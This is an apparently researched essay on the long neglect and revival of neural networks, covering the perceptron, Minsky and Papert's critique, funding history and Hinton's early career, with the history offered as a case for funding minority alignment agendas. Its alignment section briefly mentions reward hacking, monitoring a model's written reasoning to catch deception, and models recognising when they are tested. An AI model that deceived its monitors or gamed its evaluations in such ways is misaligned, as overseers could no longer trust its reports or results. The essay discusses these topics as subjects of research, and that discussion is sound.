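# The neglect and revival of neural networks as a case for funding unfashionable research

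## The argument from neural networks, and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units that learns a task from examples. Nearly all modern AI runs on neural networks, including chatbots and image generators. But for long stretches between the late 1960s and 2012, most leading AI researchers and funders thought neural networks were unpromising. They preferred symbolic AI, which tries to build intelligence from symbols and rules that people write. A few groups kept working on neural networks, and in 2012 one of them won an image-recognition contest so clearly that the field turned to neural networks.

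People who want more money for unfashionable research often cite this history. In its simplest form their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most experts in AI dismissed neural networks.
2. A few patient backers kept the work alive.
3. Neural networks turned out to matter more than the approaches the experts preferred.
4. So funders should protect some lines of research that experts dismiss.

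Meric Gertler, then president of the University of Toronto, made this argument when the university's Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In U of T News' *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of Computing', given to Hinton*, Gertler praised the three men's "determination to follow paths others had rejected" and called it proof that basic research deserves support even when results come slowly. Popular histories are more dramatic. Skynet Today's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* describes a handful of "unyielding researchers" coming through "dark decades of banishment".

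Solid evidence supports the first premise, at least for part of the period. In *Neurons Spike Back*, a social history of the field, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) report that a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money that the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave out from 1964 to 1974. The same circle had access to the few computers powerful enough for the work. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) describes symbolic researchers in the 1970s and early 1980s as having almost undisputed control of funding, graduate programmes, journals and conferences. Hardly anyone now disputes the third premise. The second premise, and the step from all three to the conclusion, need much more support.

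### One task done two ways

Reading handwritten digits illustrates the choice the experts faced. A programmer using the symbolic approach starts by writing a rule for recognizing a 9, which might be "a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right". But some people leave the loop open and others curl the tail, so the programmer has to add a rule for each variation.

*Computer Recognition of Handprinted Characters Based on Syntactic and Semantic Analysis* (1983) describes a system of this kind that Mong and Suen built at Concordia University in Montreal. People chose all the features the program used. It turned each character into a graph (a set of points joined by lines) and searched the graph for loops, concavities and edges running in different directions. To decide between digits, it also used the position of each feature in the frame and how deep and open each cavity was.

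By 1992 Suen, Nadal and colleagues had four hand-designed programs for recognizing handwritten digits, all with high recognition rates. *Computer recognition of unconstrained handwritten numerals* presents these programs and combines their answers so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. The rules worked, so Michael Nielsen's account of them in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, is too strong as history. He writes that anyone who tries to make such rules precise soon gets lost in exceptions, and that the job "seems hopeless". But Suen had by then worked on the problem for at least nine years, and a similar program for, say, Arabic letters would have needed a new set of features.

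A neural network starts from the picture itself. The programming tutorial *Hello Deep Learning* uses an image of 28 by 28 dots. The darkness of each dot is a number, so the image becomes a list of 784 numbers. The program feeds this list to 128 units. Every connection between a dot and a unit has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the dot pushes the unit up or down. Each unit multiplies every input by its weight and adds up the results:

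$$h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{784}x_{784}$$

The unit passes on *h* if it is positive and zero if it is negative. For example, a toy unit might have three inputs, 1, 0 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, −0.3 and −0.6. The sum is 0.8 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the unit passes on 0.5. If the last weight were −2, the sum would be −0.2 and the unit would pass on zero.

The 128 units form a layer. Their outputs become the inputs of another layer, and so on up to a final layer of ten units, one for each digit. The digit whose unit has the largest output is the network's answer. The connections from the image to the first 128 units alone have 100,352 weights (784 × 128), far too many to set by hand.

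The network gets its weights by learning. They start out as random numbers, so the first answers are guesses. The programmer supplies thousands of images with the right answer attached. For each one, the program measures the error, which is the gap between what the ten final units put out and what they should have put out. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and nudges the weight in the helpful direction. In symbols, with *D* for the error and *η* for a small step size, each weight *w* becomes

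$$w - \eta\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial w}$$

Backpropagation finds all these slopes efficiently by working backwards from the last layer to the first. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) counts the demonstration of backpropagation on networks with hidden layers (layers between input and output) as a key advance of the 1980s. Nielsen's digit reader is 74 lines long and gets more than 96% of digits right. None of those lines mentions a loop or a stroke, and a programmer who wanted the network to read letters would mostly need to change the examples.

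As Cardon and colleagues describe it, people gave the older kind of machine rules and got answers, while they give the learning kind examples with their answers and get something that takes the place of the rules. Connectionism is the research tradition that tries to explain or build intelligence in this second way, and deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. The symbolic camp had a respectable reason to prefer rules, since a person can read a rule about loops and say why the program called a shape a 9, but nobody can do that by looking at 100,352 weights.

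### Ten dates

Most of the dates below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The year of Rosenblatt's death comes from Cardon and colleagues, and the events of 2004 and 2012 come from U of T News.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Frank Rosenblatt proposes the perceptron, an early neural network |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish a critique of perceptrons |
| 1971 | Rosenblatt dies |
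| 1980 | Kunihiko Fukushima publishes the neocognitron, a network for recognising patterns |
| 1982 | John Hopfield publishes a network that stores memories |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrate backpropagation |
| mid-1990s | American banks use neural networks to read cheques |
| 2004 | Hinton sets up a Canadian research programme that includes LeCun and Bengio |
| 2006 | Hinton and two colleagues publish a way to train deep networks layer by layer |
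| 2012 | Hinton and two students win the ImageNet image-recognition contest |

### Alignment research and its agendas

Some people now apply the argument to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A company might want an assistant that gives honest answers, for example, but end up training one that flatters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on comments from more than 100 conference participants, similarly defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds in its glossary that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

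The word "alignment" covers more disagreement than these definitions suggest. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) found three separate aims behind it. Some researchers want systems that reliably do the task a user sets. Others want systems that do not worsen social ills such as misinformation or discrimination. A third group wants to prevent future systems, more capable than people, from pursuing goals of their own and escaping human control. These aims can conflict. A method that stops a model from making up facts helps users and may reduce misinformation. It also makes the model more competent, which a researcher who fears a takeover may see as a drawback unless other safeguards come with it. An expert may therefore dismiss an alignment proposal because it serves a different aim from their own, even if the evidence for it is sound.

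A research agenda is a sustained line of work with its own view of the problem and of what would solve it. An early example in this field is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper turned philosophers' worries about advanced AI into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

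Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, describes each agenda by its "theory of change", the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer. In one agenda, people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The theory of change is that these readers can catch deception before it does harm. This depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting the process that produces the model's answers, and training could make it less accurate. An agenda counts as a minority agenda when most researchers and funders in its field consider it unpromising.

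### Herding

Experts may agree that a research agenda is unpromising because the evidence is against it, or because they are following one another. In the second case, called herding, researchers or funders pursue the same lines of research because others do, to a greater extent than their own evidence supports.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that rational people can form a herd. Suppose ten funders choose in turn between symbolic AI and neural networks. Each has one equally reliable piece of private evidence and can see the earlier choices. The first two have evidence for symbolic AI and fund it. The third has evidence for neural networks, but she infers from the earlier choices that two pieces of evidence point the other way, so she funds symbolic AI too. She would have funded it whichever evidence she had, so later funders learn nothing from her choice. The fourth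 funder is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All ten fund symbolic AI, even if eight of them have evidence for neural networks.

It is uncertain how often science behaves like this. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), the philosopher Michael Strevens defines herding as one research programme having many more researchers than would be best for society. He treats it as a failure of a system that can work well. Scientists get credit for being first, and a newcomer to a crowded programme has a poor chance of that, so ambitious people have a reason to try less crowded ones. Where this incentive works, most ideas that few people work on don't deserve more researchers.

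Anyone who cites neural networks as a case of herding has to show that the incentive to be first failed in AI. The funding figures from Cardon and colleagues make this plausible for the years around 1970, because the hope of being first does little to motivate a researcher who cannot get a grant or time on a large computer.

### Four questions

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. People remember neural networks because they succeeded. Judging a strategy by its remembered successes without counting its failures is survivorship bias, and a funder who backs dismissed ideas will also fund ideas that fail. How strong a conclusion the history can support depends on four questions.

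It is unclear how neglected the work really was. Hinton told U of T News that psychology was different from computer science, and that many psychologists believed in neural networks. Cardon and colleagues compared citations to about 106,000 connectionist publications with citations to about 65,500 symbolic ones, and found connectionist work clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s, when Hinton's circle was supposedly being ignored. But their search covered all of science, using terms such as "artificial neural network", so it counts a physicist who used a network to sort data the same as an AI researcher who built a career on one. Still, if the work was doing well in other departments, it had less need of a patient backer.

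It is also unclear whether more money would have brought success sooner. Discover Magazine's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes a history of AI, according to which early successes led people to exaggerate what neural networks could do, given the limits of the electronics of the time. If weak machines were the main obstacle, a grant ten times larger in 1975 would have produced little except more papers. Funders would have done better to keep a few researchers trained and employed until computers were powerful enough, which is a case for small grants over a long time.

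It is harder to say whether a funder could have picked out neural networks at the time. Hinton says that he, LeCun and Bengio all believed neural networks "would win in the end". They were right, but people whose ideas fail are often just as sure, so a funder could not have relied on their confidence. The funder needed some sign, visible in 1975 or 1995, that set neural networks apart from other unpopular ideas. If there was no such sign, the history supports at most spreading money thinly over many dismissed ideas and expecting to lose most of it.

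Finally, the lesson may not hold for alignment. Fifty-five years passed between Rosenblatt's proposal and the ImageNet result, and alignment researchers may have much less time. They also lack anything like ImageNet, where every entrant faced the same images and the lowest error rate won. Jha and colleagues found that researchers disagree about the aim of alignment, so they will not easily agree on a score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that some models have begun to show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes their results harder to trust. A funder could therefore back the right minority agenda and still have no clear way to tell that it had worked.

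## The perceptron and its critics, 1957 to 1971

Frank Rosenblatt finished a doctorate in psychology at Cornell University in 1956 and joined the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. A year later he proposed the perceptron, which was as much a model of the brain as a machine. He wanted to show that simple units with largely random connections could learn to sort pictures without rules written by a programmer. The Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's agency for funding science, paid for the work.

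In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran drew on interviews with many of the people involved. He describes the first full machine, the Mark I, which filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Each association unit took signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed, random connections. Only the weights between the association units and the output units could change, and a small motor adjusted each one.

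The Navy presented the project to the press in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on a Weather Bureau computer and showed it 100 squares, each on the left or right of the picture. It identified the side correctly 97 times. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the New York Times headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". According to an earlier Times report, the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The demonstration was much more modest. The perceptron could tell left from right because it classed two pictures as alike if they lit many of the same sensors. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles if both had appeared at random on either side.

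### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt published his learning rule in 1960. One output unit with two inputs is enough to show how it works. Each input is 1 (on) or 0 (off), and the unit fires, giving the answer 1, when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold *θ*:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \ge \theta$$

The trainer shows the unit an example and compares its answer with the right one. If they match, nothing changes. If the unit should have fired but didn't, the trainer adds a fixed amount to the weight of every input that is on and lowers the threshold by the same amount. If the unit fired when it shouldn't have, the trainer does the reverse.

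Suppose the unit has to learn "or", which means firing when at least one input is on. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, the step is 1, and the trainer goes through the four possible inputs in order, again and again. The unit makes five mistakes:

| Inputs | Unit's answer | Right answer | New *w*₁ | New *w*₂ | New *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
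| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the fifth correction both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1, and the unit gets all four cases right.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights and threshold gets every example right, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting values and any order of examples, as long as each example keeps recurring. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, did not believe the claim when he first heard it. He later said he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

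Yuxi Liu, in *Reading Perceptrons* (2023), gives a short proof that also limits the number of corrections. Treat the threshold as one more weight, attached to an input that is always on, so that the weights form a single list *w*. Start with all of them at zero. Suppose some solution, scaled to length 1, gets every example right by a margin of at least *γ*. Each correction moves *w* at least *γ* further in the direction of that solution, so after *n* corrections *w* is at least *nγ* long. But the trainer makes a correction only when *w* has the example wrong, so the correction points at right angles to *w* or partly against it. By Pythagoras's theorem, it adds at most *R*² to the squared length of *w*, where *R* is the length of the longest example. Together these give

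$$n\gamma \le \lVert w\rVert \le \sqrt{n}\,R, \quad\text{so}\quad n \le (R/\gamma)^2$$

For the "or" example, *R* is √3 and the best available *γ* is 1/3, which allows up to 27 corrections.

The theorem promises nothing when no setting of the weights does the job. A very simple task is enough to show this.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or means firing when exactly one of the two inputs is on. A single unit that computed it would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible input:

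$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\text{, silent:}\quad & 0 < \theta \\
(1,0)\text{, fires:}\quad & w_1 \ge \theta \\
(0,1)\text{, fires:}\quad & w_2 \ge \theta \\
(1,1)\text{, silent:}\quad & w_1 + w_2 < \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, the sum is greater than *θ*, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so training cannot find any.

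Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives a weight of 1 from each input and −2 from the hidden unit. When one input is on, the sum is 1, so the output unit fires. When both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

Researchers knew the limits of a single layer at least eight years before Minsky's book. Olazaran cites a 1961 survey in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate these "extremely severe" limits. Hawkins thought adding layers was the most attractive solution, but said nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between. Setting three weights by hand is easy, but Rosenblatt's rule can't set the weights of a large network with hidden units, because it requires the right answer for each unit it corrects, and nobody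 knows in advance what a hidden unit's right answer is.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had been at the Bronx High School of Science with Rosenblatt and had worked on neural networks before turning to symbolic AI. In the early 1960s the two men argued so fiercely at conferences that people remembered watching them. Around 1963 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just come to MIT, set out to show what perceptrons could not do. They published their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

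The book goes far beyond exclusive-or. In a machine like the Mark I, a fixed association unit connected to both inputs can do the job of the hidden unit above. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of the picture a single association unit must connect to for the perceptron to do a given task. They called the largest such number the perceptron's order. The design was attractive because the perceptron could reach its answer by adding up many pieces of local evidence, but it can do this only if a small order is enough however large the picture grows.

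The worst case is parity, the task of saying whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron computing parity needs at least one association unit connected to every point in the picture. Liu's version of the proof starts from the fact that the right answer depends only on how many points are lit, so one can average the weights to make the final sum depend only on that number, *t*. The sum is then a polynomial in *t* whose degree is no higher than the perceptron's order. Each extra lit point flips the right answer, so the polynomial must cross the threshold once for every point in the picture. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so the order must be at least the number of points.

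The weights are also impractically large. If the sums for odd and even are to differ by at least 1, the largest weight for a picture of *N* points must be at least 2 to the power *N* − 1. For the Mark I's 400 sensors, that number has 121 digits.

Connectedness is the task of deciding whether a figure is in one piece. Minsky and Papert first considered perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small patch of the picture. They drew four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing just one end, whichever it is, joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. No unit covers both ends, so the output unit can only add the evidence from one end to the evidence from the other. This is exclusive-or with the ends of the figure as inputs, and much the same inequalities show that these perceptrons cannot compute it.

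Connectedness remains hard for a perceptron even when its units can connect to scattered points. Liu shows that the order needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. For a picture of 100 by 100 points, Minsky and Papert estimated that some units would have to connect to many hundreds of them. An ordinary step-by-step program can do the same task while remembering only two positions in the picture. This comparison favored symbolic AI, whose researchers worked with such programs.

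These mathematical results still hold, but Minsky and Papert offered no proof for the book's most famous claim. Near the end, they considered extending the perceptron to machines with many layers and wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In the same sentence, they called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right.

According to Liu, Minsky and Papert expected many-layered networks to be sterile because the networks were too powerful for the book's methods. With no limit on their connections they can compute anything, which left nothing interesting to prove about them. Minsky and Papert had little patience with experiment as a substitute for proof. They asked why one shouldn't just take a perceptron and see whether it could recognise connected figures, and answered only "No". They also suggested that a method which improves the weights by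 small local steps could get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. That is a real difficulty in principle, but backpropagation, which works by such steps, later trained many-layered networks successfully.

### Block's reply

David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970. He accepted the theorems but objected to the choice of tasks. People can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, or easily tell which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so a machine's failure at tasks that people also fail did not undermine his work.

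This argument works well for parity and less well for connectedness. People may struggle with a maze-like pattern on a book cover, but they easily see that a cup is one object and the table behind it another. Rosenblatt himself had listed fifteen open problems in his 1962 book, and he put separating a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

Block also objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the one-layer perceptron as the finished machine. Rosenblatt's group had studied it first because it was simple, and considered it "a temporary handhold". Block conceded that no existing perceptron could compete with a mouse, but said the group had always meant to go on to several layers and to feedback between them. He thought the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored".

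That last remark has held up well, but in 1970 Block had little to support it. He admitted that work on machines with more layers had been difficult and that the mathematical tools were still missing. A funder reading both sides would have found no proof for either the guess that many-layered networks would fail or the hope that they would succeed.

### Whether the book killed the field

Many accounts credit or blame *Perceptrons* for what happened next. Oregon State University's *Brief History of Perceptron Algorithm*, a page for students, dates the halt in perceptron research to around 1969 and attributes it to tasks that a single layer cannot do. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, Papert complains that the standard history gives him a part in "a romantic story" with fairy-tale resonances.

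The dates don't fit the popular story. Besides Rosenblatt's group, the two main American groups working on neural networks in the early 1960s were in California, and both had given up on them by about 1966.

Bernard Widrow led a neural network group at Stanford University. In 1960, he and his student Marcian Hoff had found their own learning rule, which adjusts each weight in proportion to the size of the error. They built a machine with 1,000 adjustable weights, then tried to train networks with two adjustable layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, the same rule worked well in antennas that learned to ignore a jamming signal, and other engineers were soon using it to clean up signals on telephone lines. Widrow turned to this work because it was producing results. When he eventually saw *Perceptrons*, he thought its theorems were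 good mathematics about machines much simpler than those he had worked on.

The other group was at the Stanford Research Institute, a separate organisation in nearby Menlo Park. Charles Rosen and his colleagues had taken up the subject after a visit from Rosenblatt, and from 1960 the US Army paid them to build a machine called Minos, which had 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test they trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols. After 75 passes it still got about five of these training slides wrong, and then the projector broke. Rosen's group couldn't train a second layer either, and he told Olazaran that "everybody was aware of that problem". When the Army money ran out, the group hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the main programming language of symbolic AI and turned to building a robot.

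So the book appeared about three years after both groups had left, but Minsky and Papert had been making its case long before then. In a widely read paper of 1961, Minsky wrote that machines like Rosenblatt's could probably never recognise figures with two separate parts. He had also been a consultant to Rosen's group. Olazaran concludes that many of the book's arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and had already had their effect. Minsky and Papert certainly meant them to affect funding. Papert wrote in 1988 that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort "dissipated" on neural networks.

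The effect of these arguments is hard to separate from that of the failures. The people who left mainly blamed the failures. Widrow said that if anything made him stop, it was the lack of success with several layers. Nils Nilsson, the leading theorist in Rosen's group, thought they had gone about as far as they could. The critics probably did more to discourage newcomers. Minsky boasted in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had come out before the book, that it "put a stop to those", and that ten years then passed without a significant one. He was not a neutral judge of his own influence, but Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, also remembered Minsky and Papert's hostility and its dampening effect.

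### Who paid, and how much

Rosenblatt stayed in the field and worked into his last years on a perceptron called Tobermory, named after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. It was meant to see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak and announce that it was a mouse. Building machines on this scale required far more money than he had.

The Office of Naval Research was probably his main source of support throughout. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that in the 1960s the office could offer 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the ARPA-funded Project MAC at MIT had 2.3 million dollars a year and spent about a third of it on AI. That is roughly 770,000 dollars a year, or about fifteen times the 50,000 dollars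 Denicoff said the office could offer.

Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had tried and failed to raise larger sums "well before" *Perceptrons* came out, when neither ARPA nor the National Science Foundation would give him what he needed. Denicoff's explanation was that Rosenblatt offered no large practical benefit. This is not entirely convincing, because the AI work in Project MAC had "few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council, and researchers at ARPA's favoured centres could treat their work as largely free of immediate applications. Either ARPA asked less of the people it already trusted, or it had other reasons for turning Rosenblatt down. Rosenblatt was also at a disadvantage with the military because he had taken part in the peace movement during the Korean War and never got a security clearance, though the Navy's research office worked with him anyway.

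Richard O'Brien, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, gave a different explanation. After Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971, O'Brien said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, and that the money had "melted like summer snow". He blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which required research funded from the Pentagon's 1970 budget to have direct military relevance.

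O'Brien's figure is far higher than Denicoff's, but it may cover several agencies and include Rosenblatt's other projects, such as experiments on whether rats could pass on memories. The amendment can explain why Rosenblatt was short of money at the end of his life, but not why he failed to win a large grant in the mid-1960s. But growth in US science funding had already slowed from about 1965, and agencies had begun to ask harder questions about results.

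Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt from the Navy's research office in the early years and defended him against his critics, doubted that more money would have helped. He told Olazaran that Rosenblatt lived in the wrong period, and that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff was also sceptical. He believed that any line of research makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years, after which "the hill climbing is very steep and very slow". Budgets seldom grow, so each exciting new field pushes an older one aside. Denicoff had often heard researchers who lost their grants insist that they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars.

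Anyone who wants to fund unfashionable research needs an answer to Denicoff. He had watched programmes come and go for some thirty years, and he was surely right that most people who asked for one more year would not have succeeded with it. But his rule, applied strictly, would have ended work on neural networks for good. It assumes that progress slows because the good ideas have run out. Progress on neural networks had stopped at one known obstacle, the training of several layers, and a great deal more followed once that was overcome.

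### How a controversy closes

Neural networks recovered slowly from the failures of the 1960s. Olazaran explains this with an idea from the sociology of science, that evidence never settles a dispute by itself because each side can keep interpreting it in its own favour, as Block did with parity. A controversy closes when one side gathers so much support that the other no longer has the means to contest its reading of the evidence. The winners here had ARPA's money, most of the students and the best access to computers. On the losing side, Rosen's group had no computer on which to simulate its networks until 1964.

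After a controversy closes, the losers' position gets worse every year, even without new evidence against them. The winners train students, who build on the accepted results and have no reason to re-examine them. Editors and funders come to see the losing idea as a past mistake. The sociologist Harry Collins compares accepted knowledge to a ship in a bottle, because once the ship is in place and the glue is dry, it's hard to believe it was ever a bundle of sticks.

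Two of Olazaran's examples show how this worked in AI. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the most important early collection of AI papers in 1963, left out neural networks because they considered progress there "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the lack of a specific competing hypothesis as part of the evidence that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols. But by then hardly anyone had the money to work on one. Olazaran argued that the official history, in which the critics showed that neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy.

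Olazaran's account differs from Banerjee's model of herding, in which people take earlier choices as evidence. For Olazaran, earlier choices also change the evidence, because a field without grants or computers produces few results, which then counts against it.

Olazaran goes too far when he writes that the technical superiority of one side is a result of closure and so cannot be its cause. A single unit could not compute exclusive-or, however much support it had from funders. Widrow wanted to train a second layer and had the students and equipment, but he couldn't do it, and rhetoric was not the reason. Closure explains why so few people tried again in the 1970s much better than it explains why the first groups stopped.

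### The case for the funders

If Rosenblatt had asked ARPA for a very large perceptron in 1966, refusing would have been a sound decision on the evidence available, even if Minsky and Papert had never written about perceptrons. Three capable groups had worked on neural networks for at least six years. All of them had struggled to train networks with several layers, a problem described in print by 1961, and none had a promising idea for solving it. Two of the three had moved to other work, though not out of hostility to neural networks. Rosenblatt himself had written that the problem needed theory as well as simulations, and a larger machine would not have supplied the theory. Meanwhile, symbolic programs had proved theorems in logic and solved a range of puzzles.

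The official may have held neural networks to a harsher standard, but that would not have made a giant perceptron a good purchase. Both camps made extravagant promises. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Rosen thought the article was partly rubbish but was pleased with the notoriety it brought his robot.

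The decision not to look for other researchers is harder to defend. The case against the large machine was strong because the obstacle was theoretical, but theoretical work costs little. A mathematician and one or two students, with some computer time, could have studied how to train several layers for about what the Navy was used to paying. Minsky and Papert proved nothing that counted against such a grant, and they had themselves called the question important.

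## Small grants that kept neural networks going, 1970 to 1988

After Rosenblatt died in 1971, the leading American AI laboratories left neural networks alone. Researchers in other fields did not. Five of the most productive worked in mathematics, engineering and psychology departments, or in industry:

| Researcher | Where | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Grossberg | MIT, then Boston University | Equations for memory and learning in networks |
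| Teuvo Kohonen | Helsinki University of Technology | Memories that recall a whole pattern from a part |
| Shun-ichi Amari | University of Tokyo | Mathematical theory of learning |
| Kunihiko Fukushima | Research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster | Layered networks for recognising shapes |
| James Anderson | Brown University | Network models of human memory |

Their employers paid their salaries, and much of the work was mathematics or small simulations, which needed little other funding. Histories of the field record far less about their grants than about ARPA's, so any total for the decade would be a guess. Universities had hired these people to do mathematics or psychology, and a broadcaster has its own reasons to study how people see, so most of this support did not come from a patron who had chosen to fund a dismissed approach to AI.

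### A student in Edinburgh

Geoffrey Hinton had less protection, because he was a student inside an AI centre. He started his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. In an interview for a history of AI at the university (Galanos, 2024), he said that Edinburgh then had the only well-funded AI centre in Britain. His supervisor was Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an eminent chemist who had switched to neural networks at about 40. Around the time Hinton arrived, Longuet-Higgins abandoned neural networks for symbolic AI, partly because of a thesis by Terry Winograd of MIT, whose program could follow typed English instructions to move simulated blocks.

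Longuet-Higgins spent the next five years trying to talk Hinton out of neural networks. Hinton repeatedly promised to switch to symbolic AI if he had no results in six months, then asked for six more. He now believes he was allowed to stay only because his father and Longuet-Higgins were both Fellows of the Royal Society, which would have made it embarrassing to throw him out.

The other students told Hinton that Minsky and Papert had proved his subject was nonsense. They also objected that neural networks could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself partway through and later picks up where it left off. So Hinton built a network that could. It drew a capital I by first drawing a T and then returning to add the bottom stroke. He ran it on a computer that about 40 researchers shared, which had 64 kilobytes of memory and later 192. When he presented the work in 1973, "there was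 no audience for it," he told Galanos. People asked why anyone would do recursion in a neural network when an ordinary program could do it easily.

In the same year, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for Britain's science funders. Hinton largely agrees with it, and says Lighthill made an exception for work on how the brain computes. But the report wiped out nearly all the AI jobs in British universities, including any he might have had. He left academia and taught without pay at a school in London. He then took a temporary research post at Sussex with the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who had been one of the few people at Edinburgh to take him seriously. The University of California, San Diego, rejected his application for another temporary post but later reversed its decision.

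### What psychology paid for

Researchers in San Diego did not object to neural networks. Hinton told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that Britain had room for only one ideology, while the American west coast was more open. Two psychologists, Donald Norman and David Rumelhart, made the difference in San Diego.

In 2024 Rumelhart, James McClelland and Hinton won the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research with unexpected benefits. The award's history of their work lists several funders. Norman got a grant from the Sloan Foundation, a private charity, to bring together young scientists from computing, physics and neuroscience, including Hinton, who arrived in 1978. In the late 1970s Rumelhart and McClelland each won a grant from the National Science Foundation to study how people read letters.

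Letters were a good test because context changes how people see them. The same three strokes can look like different letters in different words, and people recognise a letter faster inside a word than in a random string. A program that identifies each letter before looking for a word cannot explain this. Rumelhart and McClelland built a network in which units for letters and units for words influenced each other, and it behaved much like the people in the experiments.

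The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, also supported the group. *From Brain to Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, dates this money to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Golden Goose Award dates it to the mid to late 1980s, and the funding may well have covered both periods. From 1982 the researchers called themselves the Parallel Distributed Processing group, after their idea that many simple units work on a problem at once. They published two volumes under that name in 1986.

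These agencies were funding psychology. McClelland told Stanford HAI that he "was never thinking about building an AI". Symbolic theories dominated psychology too, so his approach was also unpopular there, but he could answer critics by showing that a small network made the same mistakes as people in a reading experiment. Such a result was publishable even if the network had no practical use. An AI funder in 1978 would have asked whether the network could outperform a symbolic program, and it could not.

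Relying on hosts in other fields had drawbacks. Researchers had to do the work their hosts wanted. After San Diego, Hinton moved to the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, where he designed a screen display for the managers of Britain's telephone network. David Willshaw, who had built a neural network memory at Edinburgh and was one of Hinton's few allies there, became more interested in how a frog's eye connects to its brain. Because the researchers published in the journals of half a dozen fields, they also often missed one another's results.

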